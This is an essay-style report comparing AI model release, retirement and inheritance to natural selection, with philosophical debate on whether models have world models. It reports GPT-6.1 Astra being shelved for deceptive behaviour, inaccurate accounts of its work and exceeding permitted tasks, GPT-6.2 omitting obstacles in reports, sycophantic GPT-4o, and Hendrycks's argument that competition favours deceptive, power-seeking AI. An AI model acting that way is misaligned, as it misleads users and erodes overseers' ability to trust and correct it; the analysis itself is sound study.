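OpenAI says such results inform its deployment and safety decisions, but it does not say how much weight it gives them. The audits therefore show that the measure was faulty, but not that it led the company to release the wrong model.

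### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026, but on 28 September it confirmed that it would not (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Internal tests had found more deceptive behaviour than in the model's predecessor, according to Rai (2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). In some tests the model did not accurately disclose what it had done, and it tended to go beyond the tasks it had permission to carry out.

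The model had improved in other ways. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was less prone to "laziness", or giving up when a task gets difficult. Persistence and overstepping may be hard to separate, since a model that keeps working on an obstacle instead of stopping to ask will finish more tasks but also exceed its permission more often. OpenAI had to trade one against the other, and this time it gave more weight to the safety results than to the improvement in capability.

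OpenAI planned to keep the rejected model's base and train it further with reinforcement learning for later GPT-6 models, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures*.

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that the company promoted the model's ability to do complex professional work and said it beat Anthropic's most powerful Fable model on one benchmark at a fraction of the cost. Thezvi's blog post *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's finding that the new model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, which check whether a model acts as its developers and users intend. But it was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work, which is close to one of the faults for which OpenAI had held back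 GPT-6.1. Without comparable failure rates for GPT-6.1 and GPT-6.2, outsiders cannot tell whether GPT-6.2 met the same standard or OpenAI judged it more leniently.

In these cases OpenAI compared the candidate with an earlier model. It had done the same when it released GPT-6 Astra, which it presented as better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol on a new set of tests. Such a comparison can show progress, but it can't show that either model is safe enough. thezvi argues that similar scores for the old and new models mean a loss of ground, because he expects the tests to become more misleading and the challenges to grow.

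Luck also affects tests that a candidate must pass without a failure. A model that misbehaves in 1% of runs has about a 5% chance of showing no failures in 300 runs. If 27 equally flawed candidates take the test, the chance that at least one passes is about 74%. A clean result therefore means less when a developer has tried many candidates, although real safety reviews use many different tests and nothing suggests that GPT-6.2 passed by luck. OpenAI revised its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) to add that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability.

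### What wins release and what prevents it

Capability, users' approval and low cost all count in favour of release, while safety is mostly a minimum requirement. A candidate that fails it may stay unreleased however capable it is, but one that far exceeds it probably gains less than it would from doing better at paid work. Developers also change what they require. OpenAI decided only after the GPT-4o episode that a model's personality could block a launch.

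None of these measures directly tests for a world model. A candidate with a better world model is more likely to be selected only if that model improves its results on something developers measure. If the quality of the world model has a correlation of 0.3 with the measured score, picking the top scorer of 27 candidates raises that quality by about 0.6 standard deviations on average, while with zero correlation it has no effect.

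A release decision can depend on the developer's safeguards as well as the model's own qualities. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that on 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a pause in the general release of new advanced models. The company was waiting until its systems for detecting and preventing misuse had improved, according to Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks*. The same weights could therefore be unfit for release in November and fit a few months later. Biological fitness also depends on circumstances, as when a thick coat helps an animal more in a cold winter than in a mild one.

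A developer may also keep running a model it decides not to release. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* relays a report by the news site Axios that both companies have internal systems more powerful than their public ones. An Anthropic spokesperson told Axios that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". Scripps News reports that Anthropic has also introduced a 14-day wait before it uses newly trained models in research on future ones. A model can therefore contribute to its successors without ever being released to the public.

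Release decisions thus affect how widely a model runs and for whom. The model is already complete and working when developers make these decisions, and failing a test does not make it run any less well.

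## What does retirement remove, and what do successors inherit?

Retirement ends people's access to a model without changing the model itself, and a developer can end access in one place while leaving it open in another. OpenAI might remove a model from its own app but let other companies' programs keep using it through the *API*, the interface that software uses to send requests to a model. It might later end API access too but keep the weights in storage. Only deleting every copy of the weights would destroy the model. If a developer has published the weights, it cannot fully retire the model, because anyone with a copy can keep running it.

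### What OpenAI and Anthropic promise

OpenAI's deprecations page sorts the models in its API into three states. An active model has no shutdown date, a deprecated model has one but still works, and a shut-down model no longer accepts ordinary requests. Customers get at least six months' notice for generally available models, at least three months for specialised variants, and sometimes only two weeks for previews. Some customers may be able to arrange dedicated capacity after the shutdown date. The policy covers access to the models and does not specify what happens to their weights.

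OpenAI also shuts down fine-tuned versions of a model along with the model itself, whereas an animal's offspring don't die when it does. A company that has adapted GPT-4o to its own paperwork loses the adapted version the day GPT-4o is shut down, however well it works.

Anthropic gives customers at least 60 days' notice before it retires a public model, according to its *Model deprecations*. Some platforms run by Amazon and Google set their own retirement dates, so a Claude model can be retired on one platform and still active on another.

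Anthropic promised in *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) to keep the weights of every publicly released model, and of future models it uses heavily inside the company, for at least as long as the company exists. The blogger thezvi wrote in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation* that these steps went beyond anything he had seen at other AI labs.

Before retiring a model, Anthropic also interviews it and records any preferences it has about how later models should be developed and deployed, though the company doesn't promise to act on them. In a trial interview, Claude Sonnet 3.6 asked for a standard interview procedure and more support for users attached to a particular model. In response, Anthropic wrote a standard procedure and published a support page, which changed how it retires later models but not the models themselves.

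A model can stay in use after its official retirement. *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* reports that Anthropic retired Opus 3 on 5 January 2026 but kept it available to all paying users of its app, and on request through the API. Anthropic chose this model because many users and researchers were fond of it, and has not promised to do the same for other models.

### GPT-4o

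OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, when it launched GPT-5, but restored the model within days after users objected. In November it told developers that one API version, "chatgpt-4o-latest", would shut down on 17 February 2026. OpenAI also removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT again that month. It said that users' feedback about the model had shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2.

Two older versions, dated August and November 2024, remained in the API. On 14 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it would shut them down on 14 January 2027, about 17 months after it first withdrew the model from ChatGPT. It gave three months' notice, although its current policy is to give six for generally available models unless safety or compliance requires less. OpenAI recommends GPT-6 Luna as the replacement for both these versions and GPT-5 nano.

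GPT-4o's appeal to users kept it in the app for six more months after OpenAI restored it in August 2025, but OpenAI removed it again the following February. The model had not got worse in that time. OpenAI's range of other models had changed, and so, presumably, had the number of people who would miss GPT-4o. VentureBeat reports that a critic named Terre considered the model's appeal a fault. He argued that training on human feedback had made it prone to flattery and to reinforcing delusions, and that the campaign to save it was itself evidence of the problem. On his account, the model had become so good at pleasing people that their attachment made it harder to retire.

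A trait that pleases users can keep a model in service longer even if the model doesn't plan it, just as a thick coat can help a cow live longer. Whether models ever deliberately act to avoid replacement is a separate question.

### Poor performance or a newer model?

Developers sometimes withdraw a model because it behaves badly, as OpenAI did with the sycophantic update to GPT-4o in April 2025, but routine retirement has other causes. OpenAI retires old models as it launches "safer and more capable" ones, and in a 2026 *Deprecation notice* it said it was retiring a group of models to improve reliability and make model selection simpler. Anthropic says that the cost and complexity of serving models grow roughly in proportion to the number of models, so it has to retire some to make room for new ones.

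Anthropic's retirement dates fit this explanation. The names of its older models include a date, usually close to their release, so one can estimate how long each model stayed in service by comparing that date with its retirement date.

| Claude model | Date in its name | Retirement | Months between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 3 | 29 February 2024 | 5 January 2026 | 22 |
| Haiku 3 | 7 March 2024 | 20 April 2026 | 25 |
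| Haiku 3.5 | 22 October 2024 | 19 February 2026 | 16 |
| Sonnet 3.7 | 19 February 2025 | 19 February 2026 | 12 |
| Opus 4 | 14 May 2025 | 15 June 2026 | 13 |
| Opus 4.1 | 5 August 2025 | 5 August 2026 | 12 |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 29 September 2025 | 30 November 2026 | 14 |
| Opus 4.5 | 1 November 2025 | 22 January 2027 (planned) | 15 |

The models dated 2025 all have lifespans of 12 to 15 months. Such similar lifespans would be odd if each model were retired when its own performance fell short. Anthropic also publishes an earliest retirement date for each active model, which for recent models seems to be a year after launch. Claude Haiku 4.5 had passed its date by early December 2026 but was still active, perhaps because Anthropic had only recently released a newer Haiku.

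Models are usually retired because a better or cheaper one arrives, so a model's performance matters only relative to the alternatives. Natural selection is also comparative, since the replicator equation compares each type's fitness with the population average. The persistence argument, however, starts from a limit that doesn't depend on rivals, such as how warm a cow's blood must stay for the cow to survive.

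### How retirement could affect later models

Unlike a training step, retirement changes no weights, so a retired model learns nothing from it. Retirement can affect later models only through what they inherit.

Suppose a company serves four models that it rates at 60, 64, 68 and 72 on some heritable quality, an average of 66. If it retires the two lowest, the average of the models in service rises to 70 at once. If its next models descend equally from the remaining two, and h², the heritable share of the variation, is one half, the breeder's equation predicts that the new models will average 68. But if the company builds all its new models on the one rated 72, the equation predicts an average of 69, whether or not the company has retired the others.

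The second case is probably more realistic, because developers usually retire a model after they have built its successors. When Anthropic retired Claude Opus 4 in June 2026, it had already released Opus 4.1, 4.5, 4.6, 4.7 and 4.8, so these models had already inherited whatever they took from Opus 4. Evolutionary biologists use the same reasoning to explain why natural selection does little to remove diseases that appear after an animal has reproduced.

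Retirement may still matter indirectly, by freeing computers to run new models or by provoking complaints from which developers learn what users valued. But what successors inherit depends more on which models developers choose to build on.

### What passes from one model to the next

Later models can inherit from earlier ones in several ways, and the conditions for natural selection (variation, heredity and differences in reproduction) hold to different degrees in each.

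A successor inherits the most from an existing model when developers continue training from that model's weights. The new model starts as an exact copy, and further training introduces variation. OpenAI plans to reuse the base of the unreleased GPT-6.1 Astra, which shows that a model doesn't have to succeed in public to have successors.

Developers can also use *distillation*, training a new model to reproduce an older one's outputs. *Self-Replicating Language Models* (Hintze, 2026) measured how much of a small model's ability this transfers. The parent was Qwen3-0.6B-Base, a language model with 0.6 billion weights trained on about 36 trillion tokens. Hintze trained a child network of the same design, starting from random weights, to match the parent's predictions on text the parent had generated. After two billion tokens, the child had recovered about a third of the parent's lead over random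 guessing on a set of benchmarks. It was also more likely to reproduce facts that the parent had predicted with high confidence.

Hintze's best-fitting curve levels off at about 0.41 of the parent's lead, but a straight line fits the data equally well, so it is unclear whether there is a ceiling. The distillation was also done on a hobbyist's budget and used only the parent's own text. Large companies can afford far more training and can mix in other data, so they probably lose less of the parent's lead.

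Inheritance through data is looser. Models write text that ends up on the internet and in the training data of later models, including those of rival companies. A popular model writes more of this text, and retirement stops it from writing any. Data is therefore the only route by which longer service directly increases a model's influence on its successors. But each successor learns from a great many writers, most of them human. Dalla Riva adds that text written by models changes the world that later models have to describe, much as animals alter the environment in which their descendants live.

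Finally, developers reuse *recipes*: network designs, training methods and ways of preparing data. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks (2023) counts this as heredity even when a company trains a new model from scratch. He requires only "retention", meaning that later versions resemble earlier ones, and argues that the Price equation requires nothing more.

This makes heredity easy to find, but it also makes a product's ancestor hard to identify. Hendrycks uses web browsers as an example. Microsoft ended Internet Explorer in 2022 and moved to Edge, a new browser built on the same underlying technology as Google's Chrome. Edge is Internet Explorer's successor as a brand, but its technology is closer to Chrome's. Two models named Claude, or two named GPT, may likewise share less than their names suggest, and outsiders seldom know how much they share.

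The route of inheritance matters if the trait is a world model. Copied weights carry over any internal structure the parent had, although further training may damage it. Distillation trains the child to reproduce the parent's behaviour, but the child has to form its own structure to do so. Reusing the parent's training recipe passes on only the conditions under which such a structure once developed. So even if developers consistently preferred models with good world models, some forms of inheritance would preserve the result much better than others.

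### When do lineages evolve?

Dalla Riva states conditions under which families of trained models evolve in Darwin's sense. Successors must inherit substantial structure from their predecessors, which can be weights, design, recipe or data. Inherited changes must make lineages differ in which states of the world they can distinguish in their predictions. Developers must be more likely to keep, copy or build on lineages that are more successful in use. This success must reflect how the whole model performs across the relevant tasks.

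Commercial lineages could plausibly meet these conditions to some degree. But the conditions establish only that selection occurs, not where it leads. For that, Dalla Riva needs a stricter set:

- Each model distinguishes the same states throughout its evaluation.
- Its fitness depends only on how much predictive accuracy it loses by failing to distinguish states, and not on which other models exist.
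- Its chance of becoming a parent is proportional to its fitness.
- Successors draw the same distinctions as their parent, except for changes that occur with fixed probabilities.
- Each generation depends only on the one before it.

Under these assumptions, a population of lineages follows a version of the replicator equation that includes mutation and chance. On average, selection favours models that distinguish between the states that matter to their tasks. This result relies on Dalla Riva's theorem about what minimises the loss. Even so, the population can approach only the best model reachable through the available mutations.

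He doubts that the market for language models satisfies all these assumptions. He finds them more plausible for experimental populations of tiny models, and offers the theory as a source of hypotheses. Some departures from the theory seem harmless to him, because distillation, borrowed designs and deliberate engineering may speed up the search without changing its result. He worries more that the ranking of models might depend on which other models are present, that the tasks might change quickly, and that engineers might change the goal itself.

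All three seem to happen in practice. A cheap model may be valuable while the best models are expensive, then become worthless when their prices fall. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as the standard coding benchmark, then withdrew the recommendation within months. After the GPT-4o episode, it also changed the goal by making personality a reason to block a launch. Developers don't choose parent models in proportion to fitness, since they may build several products on one base and nothing on the runner-up. Selection does occur among commercial lineages, but Dalla Riva's equations probably don't predict where it leads.

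### Language models that reproduce by themselves

Hintze's main experiments show how lineages develop when no developer chooses among them. His simplest replicator is a program of 1,791 characters. A surrounding system runs the program, which trains a small language model to reproduce the program's own text. The system then samples that text from the new model and runs it in turn. It never inspects the text or selects among variants, and any copying errors are mutations.

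In each of three generations, 14 or 15 of 20 offspring were exact copies. Every mutation in the others was fatal, because almost any change breaks a computer program. When Hintze added comments, which the computer ignores, one harmless mutation turned "ever" into "evs.", and all 20 of that mutant's offspring inherited the change.

Hintze then started a population of 100 from a poor copier and gave each member the same computing budget. Members that used less of it for training had more left for offspring, but only offspring that worked could reproduce. Over 16 generations, the share of exact copies among a member's offspring rose from 5.5% to 92%.

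In an earlier version of this experiment, Hintze chose parents by how few resources they used in training, without counting how many of their offspring worked. A mutant that barely trained its model used the fewest. In generation 17 it took 99 of the 100 places for parents, and because its offspring could not reproduce, the population went extinct in the next generation. Resource use served as a score, as in developer selection, and the population's score had improved until then. A company that chose models by a bad measure would be in a similar position, except that its engineers could notice the problem and return to an earlier checkpoint.

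Hintze also followed single lineages to see what they keep. One lineage carried 100 facts, such as the capital of France, but selection did not depend on whether its models could still answer questions about them. After 300 steps, 26 of the facts contained errors and the model answered 84 of the questions correctly.

Another lineage carried a set of rules for a simple game. An agent has to catch small falling blocks and avoid large ones, but it has a blind spot and can't tell the two apart at a glance. Without memory, it can handle at most 77.5% of the trials. Selection on the game score produced perfect rules by step 107. These rules relied on memory, and the agent scored 50% when its memory was disabled. This is a very small example of selection between generations favouring internal states that keep track of the environment. It happened because the agent could not win the game without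 them and because Hintze had made the rules mutate far more often than the rest of the program.

Copying weights directly worked less well. Exact copies introduce no variation, so a lineage of them can't evolve, and Hintze therefore had the replicators alter some weights at random whenever they copied themselves. At the highest mutation rate most populations died out, but twelve survived after a two-character change in each disabled the instruction to mutate. From then on, their replicators produced perfect copies and stopped evolving.

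Commercial lineages avoid this dead end because engineers introduce variation from outside. They can copy a model's weights exactly and then train the copy to be different. Because engineers do the copying, a commercial model doesn't need to be able to reproduce. Developer selection therefore has no particular tendency to favour traits that help a replicator copy itself accurately.

### Selection by lasting longer

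Some theorists think selection doesn't require reproduction. The philosopher Frédéric Bouchard and the biologist Ford Doolittle have each defended accounts in which things can be selected for how long they last. Arthur's cumulative selection also allows this. These accounts might seem to suit AI models, which have no offspring in the ordinary sense.

Whether selection can favor what lasts longer depends on what is being compared. If Anthropic keeps the weights of all its public models, they all last equally long in storage, so selection has nothing to act on. Time in service does differ between models, but only by a few months among Anthropic's recent ones. Lineages differ more, because a company that keeps improving its models can keep a product line going for years while a competitor's line ends. Retirement then helps the lineage last, since each old model makes room for a better one. This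 resembles the way an animal's body replaces its worn-out cells, except that the company's staff do the replacing.

### Natural selection or domestication?

Hendrycks expects selection among AI systems to favour selfish ones. He defines selfishness as behaviour that spreads a system's own information, often at others' expense, whether or not the system intends it. In his biological example, a male lion kills another male's cubs, and their mother then mates with the killer sooner. Lions that cared for all cubs would leave fewer cubs of their own.

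Hendrycks applies this to AI through competition between companies. Suppose one firm tells its AI agents never to break the law, and another tells them only not to get caught. The second firm's agents have more options and will sometimes do better, so other firms face pressure to copy them. Checking every decision slows a firm down, so oversight weakens too. He points out that a system may spread because it *appears* useful. Over many generations, he argues, the most influential systems will tend to be deceptive and to seek power, even if some developers build safe ones.

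The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich disagree in *The Selfish Machine?*, because they think selection by people who can plan ahead is more like domestication than natural selection. Nobody chooses which wild lions breed, but farmers choose which cattle do, and they have reason to prefer placid animals to dangerous ones.

The release decisions of 2026 partly support this comparison. Holding back GPT-6.1 Astra, which was persistent but overstepped its permissions, was much like refusing to breed from a strong but aggressive bull. It also shows that a company under heavy competition can, at least once, reject the kind of trait that Hendrycks expects competition to favour.

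GPT-4o is a better example for Hendrycks's argument. OpenAI released a sycophantic version because users liked it, and later restored the model it had meant to withdraw because users wanted it back. Developers' foresight helps only with traits that they can see and are in a position to reject.

In both comparisons, AI systems vary and people copy some more than others. The comparisons differ on who controls the copying and what those people want. At present developers control it, which favours Boudry and Friederich's comparison with domestication. Hendrycks's prediction depends on that control weakening as companies delegate more decisions to AI systems, including the design of the next generation. If that happened, the domestication comparison would no longer fit, because domesticated animals do not choose which of them breed.

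## Is scoring well the same kind of thing as staying alive?

Farmers decide which cows breed, but a dairy cow still maintains herself by digesting food and keeping her body warm. AI systems have never maintained themselves, so any similarity between scoring well and staying alive must come from something other than self-maintenance.

A bacterium swimming towards sugar is a useful comparison because it does little except keep itself going. If it finds no food, it starves and breaks down. It is at risk of starving the whole time it swims. Sugar is good for it and poison is bad for it because of what its own chemistry needs. Its swimming also changes how much sugar reaches it. The table compares it on these four features with a network in training, a *frozen* model (one in service whose weights no longer change) and a lineage.

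| | Bacterium | Network in training | Frozen model | Lineage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does failure damage it? | Yes, it dies | No, the program adjusts it | No, though its owner may withdraw it | Yes, the line may end |
| Does the pressure act while it runs? | Yes, constantly | Yes, after every batch | No | Only between models |
| Does the standard come from its own needs? | Yes | No | No | No, developers set it |
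| Can it act on the conditions of its survival? | Yes, by swimming | Not on fixed text; partly when it trains on a reward | Indirectly, through users | Indirectly, through text, revenue and research |

### Damage and timing

Almost every training step overwrites a network's old weights, including steps on batches that the network predicted well, and the new version usually works better. The changes that follow bad predictions are therefore weak grounds for saying that failure destroys the old version.

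This defeats the most direct form of the persistence argument, which treats existence itself as evidence. We can infer that a living cow regulates her blood, because cows that fail to do so die. The existence of a file of weights isn't similar evidence of success, because failed checkpoints exist too. Being in service is still evidence, since a model that has answered paying customers for a year must have scored well enough on something its developer cared about. Concluding that it has a world model also requires the theorems about regulators, which apply whether or not failure damages the regulator.

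Pressure can shape behaviour long after it has ended, so its timing matters less than one might expect. A cow shivers because, generations ago, cold weather killed animals that didn't, and she doesn't have to come close to death to learn to do it. A language model can likewise follow a conversation because, during training, it had to use the first 499 tokens of a text to predict the 500th well. This is true even of a frozen model, whose weights stay the same after a wrong answer and whose developers may never hear of the mistake.

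Past selection or training can explain why a system tracks the kinds of change that its ancestors met or its training data contained, but it gives no reason to expect the system to keep up with new kinds of change. Bacteria that cannot cope with a new poison die. A frozen model whose training data end in March will keep describing the world as it was in March unless someone supplies newer information, but being out of date does it no harm.

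### Self-production and goals of one's own

Organizational and enactive philosophers object mainly to the third row of the table. They start from the work of the Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela, who called living things *autopoietic*, or self-producing. Jaeger (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, explains the idea with a single cell. The cell's metabolism makes proteins, nucleic acids and fats. These fold and assemble into working parts only in a closely regulated internal fluid. The cell regulates that fluid by moving substances across its membrane, which is itself one of the assembled parts. Each process depends on the others and helps to sustain them, which theorists call *organizational closure*. A candle flame also draws in fuel and keeps going, but it doesn't build the structures that channel the flow.

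Jaeger thinks goals arise in this way. An organism's first goal is to go on existing, and nobody gave it that goal. He also accepts a version of the persistence argument, since he holds that survival requires internal predictive models, though he counts even the mechanism a bacterium uses to tell toxins from nutrients as such a model. An algorithm's goals, by contrast, always come from whoever supplied its instructions and data. He concludes that an algorithm *is* a model of something rather than really *having* a model of the world. A language model is a model of language, and a self-driving car's software is a model of traffic.

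The self-driving car is an awkward example for Jaeger, because software that models traffic well enough to drive is tracking part of the world, no matter who wants the car to arrive. He distinguishes two sources of goals but does not show that a system tracks the world less well when its goal comes from someone else. He also concludes that algorithms are extremely unlikely to reach general intelligence, but this is partly a matter of definition, because he counts setting one's own goals as part of general intelligence.

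*An Organizational Account of Biological Functions* (Mossio, Saborido and Moreno, 2009) uses closure to explain what a function is. A heart has the function of pumping because pumping helps to maintain the body, which in turn maintains the heart. The body's present organization sets the standard by which a heart can fail. The circles that Ding and colleagues found in networks trained on modular addition would then have no function, because they help the network add, but adding does not maintain the network.

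One could treat the company and its AI system as a single unit, since a popular AI system brings in revenue and the company spends some of it on the servers that run the system. But then the company is what maintains itself, and the persistence argument gives a reason to expect that the *company* models its surroundings. The AI system would have a function within the company, as a heart does within an animal, and a heart can function without modelling the animal's surroundings.

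Lineages fit this account a little better. *Biological Organization and Cross-Generation Functions* (Saborido, Mossio and Moreno, 2011) extends it to traits whose effects reach the next generation, such as reproductive traits. Developers already use current models in research on later ones. If models did most of the work of building, running and paying for their successors, a lineage might have closure of its own. At present, much of that work and money still comes from engineers and customers.

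Closure alone doesn't explain why a bacterium swims, since a cell could keep producing itself until the sugar ran out and then stop. The cognitive scientist Ezequiel Di Paolo therefore added *adaptivity*, the ability to detect that one's state is drifting towards the limit of survival and to act before reaching it. Conant and Ashby's cow is adaptive in this sense when she feels the wind on her skin and burns more fuel before her blood cools.

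Barandiaran and Almendros (2024), in *Transforming Agency*, apply both ideas to ChatGPT. They require an agent to produce or at least sustain itself as something distinct from its surroundings, to get its standards from what it needs to do that, and to be the source of its own interactions with its surroundings. A bacterium meets all three conditions. They conclude that ChatGPT fails the first two, because people maintain it and its loss function comes from outside, but partly meets the third. It acts only when prompted, but it uses its own output as input, and engineers can give it more initiative by adding memory, planning routines and tools.

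As further evidence that ChatGPT has no standard of its own, Barandiaran and Almendros point out that it can often identify its mistakes when asked but does not notice them unprompted. This evidence is weaker than their point about the loss, because they also describe "reasoning" models with self-evaluation built in. Engineers can supply a standard that the system then applies by itself.

Their example of a hospital patient shows the scope of the objection. When a nurse takes care of him, he gets what he needs, but he isn't acting, because the nurse is the source of what happens. He still keeps his world model, so the example shows that a system can have one without currently maintaining itself. It doesn't show that a system can acquire one without self-maintenance, because the patient acquired his while he was looking after himself.

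Barandiaran and Almendros also allow that self-maintenance need not be chemical. A person is partly a network of habits, which last because the person keeps exercising them. Something similar happens in training on a reward, which can reinforce only responses that the model produces. Producing a rewarded response therefore helps to preserve the tendency to produce it. This is probably the closest that training comes to a self-sustaining pattern, but it depends on a reward from outside and stops when training does.

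If the enactivists are right, developer selection cannot support an argument from persistence to meaning, such as an argument that something *matters* to a model as sugar matters to the bacterium. This objection does not affect an argument that concludes only that a model tracks something.

### Functions from a history of selection

The philosophers Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander hold a *selected-effects* view, on which a trait's function is whatever it did in earlier generations that made selection favour it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*, proponents usually have in mind natural selection or some similar process. *Teleosemantics* adds that internal states represent things because they have functions of this kind. For example, the state that makes a toad snap at passing flies represents a fly because earlier toads with that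 state were better at catching flies. It misrepresents when the toad snaps at a pellet. The account does not depend on the toad's present efforts to stay alive.

Training also gives a network a history. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) treats it as artificial selection, so the function of a configuration of weights depends on its role in reducing the loss. Training has no reproducing population, so this requires a looser notion of selection than the biological one. Garson (2016) provides one in *A generalized selected effects theory of function*, where he replaces the requirement of reproduction with the requirement that the trait helped its bearer outlast others in a population.

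*Functions and Populations* (2024) still requires a population, which it describes as a collection of individuals that affect each other's chances of persisting or reproducing. A lone network has no such rivals, but the circles inside it may, since they seem to compete for limited room. Some circles outlasted others largely because they had a head start, so the winners have no function that the losers lacked. But circles in general presumably outlasted patterns that didn't help the network add, and they lasted because they helped. Adding is therefore a good candidate for their function.

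Two other philosophers, Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière, make the most developed case for language models in *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023). In a later blog post on the paper, they require that an internal state carry information about the world and that selection have favoured the state because this information helped the system persist or reproduce. They argue that fine-tuning meets this requirement because internal states that help a model give true answers persist through it. But this replaces the system's persistence with the state's. A toad's fly-catching state lasts because it keeps toads alive. Training preserves a network's state, but the network did not need that state to go on existing. Garson's theory might accommodate this by treating the competing patterns as the population. Training would then select a pattern within the system, whereas the persistence argument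 is about the system as a whole.

Even if these states have functions, it is unclear what they track. The harder case for the view that they track the world is *pre-training*, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) argues that the probability of a word given the preceding words drives the updates at this stage. The training procedure does not detect when a probable continuation is false. *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (2024) also finds it hard to identify a function in pre-training that involves the world. Mallory, in *Teleosemantics for neural word embeddings*, studies a simpler algorithm that turns each word into a list of numbers, and concludes that the lists describe the contexts in which words appear.

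Coelho Mollo and Millière rely mainly on fine-tuning. They distinguish a model's proximate function, predicting the next token, from the ultimate functions it serves by doing so. They argue that when raters rank answers partly by truthfulness, the model's success depends on how things are, so it acquires the ultimate function of producing true statements. They don't see it as a problem that a model learns about the world only through people, since testimony connects most people's thoughts to enriched uranium even though they have never handled it.

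*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* replies that fine-tuning directs a model's representations towards human *beliefs*. Cojocariu (2026) similarly argues in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’* that a language model's history of selection gets its connection to the world from human raters.

The toad example suggests a way to decide between them. A toad snaps at any small dark moving thing, but its internal state is commonly said to represent flies because flies, not pellets, fed its ancestors. In training on human ratings, approval plays the role that food played for the toad's ancestors. If raters believed that the Great Wall of China was visible from the Moon, training would strengthen whatever internal states agreed with them. The history of selection cannot separate truth from approval when raters are right, but it favors approval when they are wrong. So by the selected-effects view's own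 reasoning, the critics seem to be right about human ratings.

Automatic checks are a better example for Coelho Mollo and Millière's argument. Whether code passes a sound test depends on what the code does, not on what anyone believes about it. They point to recent robot models that learn from images, movements and the results of those movements together. Training preserves some of these models' internal states because those states help the robot bring about a particular outcome.

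But these disputes are about what a state represents, whereas a world model in the sense used here depends on structure and use. Donald Davidson's "Swampman" thought experiment illustrates the difference. Swampman is physically and functionally indistinguishable from an ordinary person but has no evolutionary history, so on a strict historical view his internal states represent nothing. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) presents this as a challenge to historical theories. If a faulty disk happened to fill up with exactly the weights of a well-trained model, those weights would also represent nothing on this view. They would still predict just as well, and any structure in them that tracked the environment would serve for the same tasks. A history of selection is a reason to expect such structure, but the structure could exist without it. The argument for tracking therefore does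 not depend on which account of function is right.

### Training loss and surprisal

The closest formal link between training and staying alive is surprisal (−log p). According to the free energy principle, persisting systems keep surprisal low by reducing an upper bound on it. A language model's usual training loss is its average surprisal per token. The model outputs each token's probability, and the token surprisals add up to the surprisal of the whole text, so training can reduce surprisal itself rather than a bound on it.

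In *Predictive Minds*, Kulveit, von Stengel and Leventov (2023) build on this likeness using *active inference*, the theory that animals reduce prediction error both by revising their expectations and by acting. In their analogy, training is perception and text is the sensory input. Since text reflects the world, a learner with enough capacity should come to model the world behind it. They compare the model to a person who hears only snatches of conversation from different speakers and years, in no order. If someone in one snatch draws a sword and threatens heretics, the listener has to consider whether it comes from medieval history, a fantasy tale or a video game. They think this is also why models state falsehoods with confidence.

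The likeness ends when one asks how a system can lower its surprisal. Let q be the distribution of what a system actually meets and p the distribution it expects. Then

average surprisal = H(q) + D(q‖p).

H(q), the entropy, measures how varied the system's input is. D(q‖p), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the expectations are from the truth, and is never negative.

Suppose a cow expects warm air with probability 0.9 and cold air with probability 0.1, but the air in her field is cold half the time. Her average surprisal, using natural logarithms, is 1.20. If she changed both probabilities to 0.5, it would fall to 0.69, and no further revision could lower it. If she kept her original expectations and moved to a shed where the air is warm 90% of the time, it would fall to 0.33.

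Pre-training on fixed text allows a model only to revise its predictions. The text determines H(q), so the model can reduce only the divergence. Revision alone would not help the cow, since expecting the cold does not make her warmer. The free energy principle accounts for this because p describes the states in which animals of that kind are normally found. For a cow those are states with warm blood, and she cannot revise p at will. A language model in pre-training has no such constraint on p and learns to expect whatever the text contains.

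High surprisal also doesn't damage a model, whereas an animal that kept encountering states highly improbable for its kind would soon die. An untrained model that gives equal probability to each of 50,000 tokens has a loss of about 10.8, but its weights are as intact as those of a fully trained model.

The free energy version of the persistence argument therefore carries over only in part. Lowering the loss on varied text means bringing p closer to q, and modelling whatever produced the text is one way to do that. But the theory infers low surprisal from the fact that a system lasts, whereas a file can last at any level of surprisal. *Teleosemantics and the free energy principle* argues that any system that persists in a steady state away from equilibrium through active inference has a proper function. Stored weights do not gain a function this way, because a disk keeps them even with the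 power off.

### Acting on the world behind the data

Pezzulo and colleagues (2024), in *Generating meaning*, consider action the crucial difference between organisms and generative AI. An organism uses its model to control the interactions with the world that keep it alive, so the model must capture the effects of the organism's own actions, and the organism keeps testing it by intervening. They call the models that generative AI learns passive, and argue that genuine understanding requires acting on the world.

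Kulveit and colleagues had already answered an earlier version of this argument by saying that the difference is mostly one of degree. A language model's outputs do change the world, because people publish them, carry out the plans in them and connect them to other software. But those effects mostly didn't feed back into the model's training, since in 2023 a new generation appeared only about once a year. They expected developers to close this gap in three ways, each giving tighter feedback than the last. A model's outputs could end up in its successor's training text, developers could fine-tune later versions on conversations with users, or they could update a model continuously as people used it.

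OpenAI's sycophantic GPT-4o update took roughly the second route, but that loop ran through users' approval and not through prediction error.

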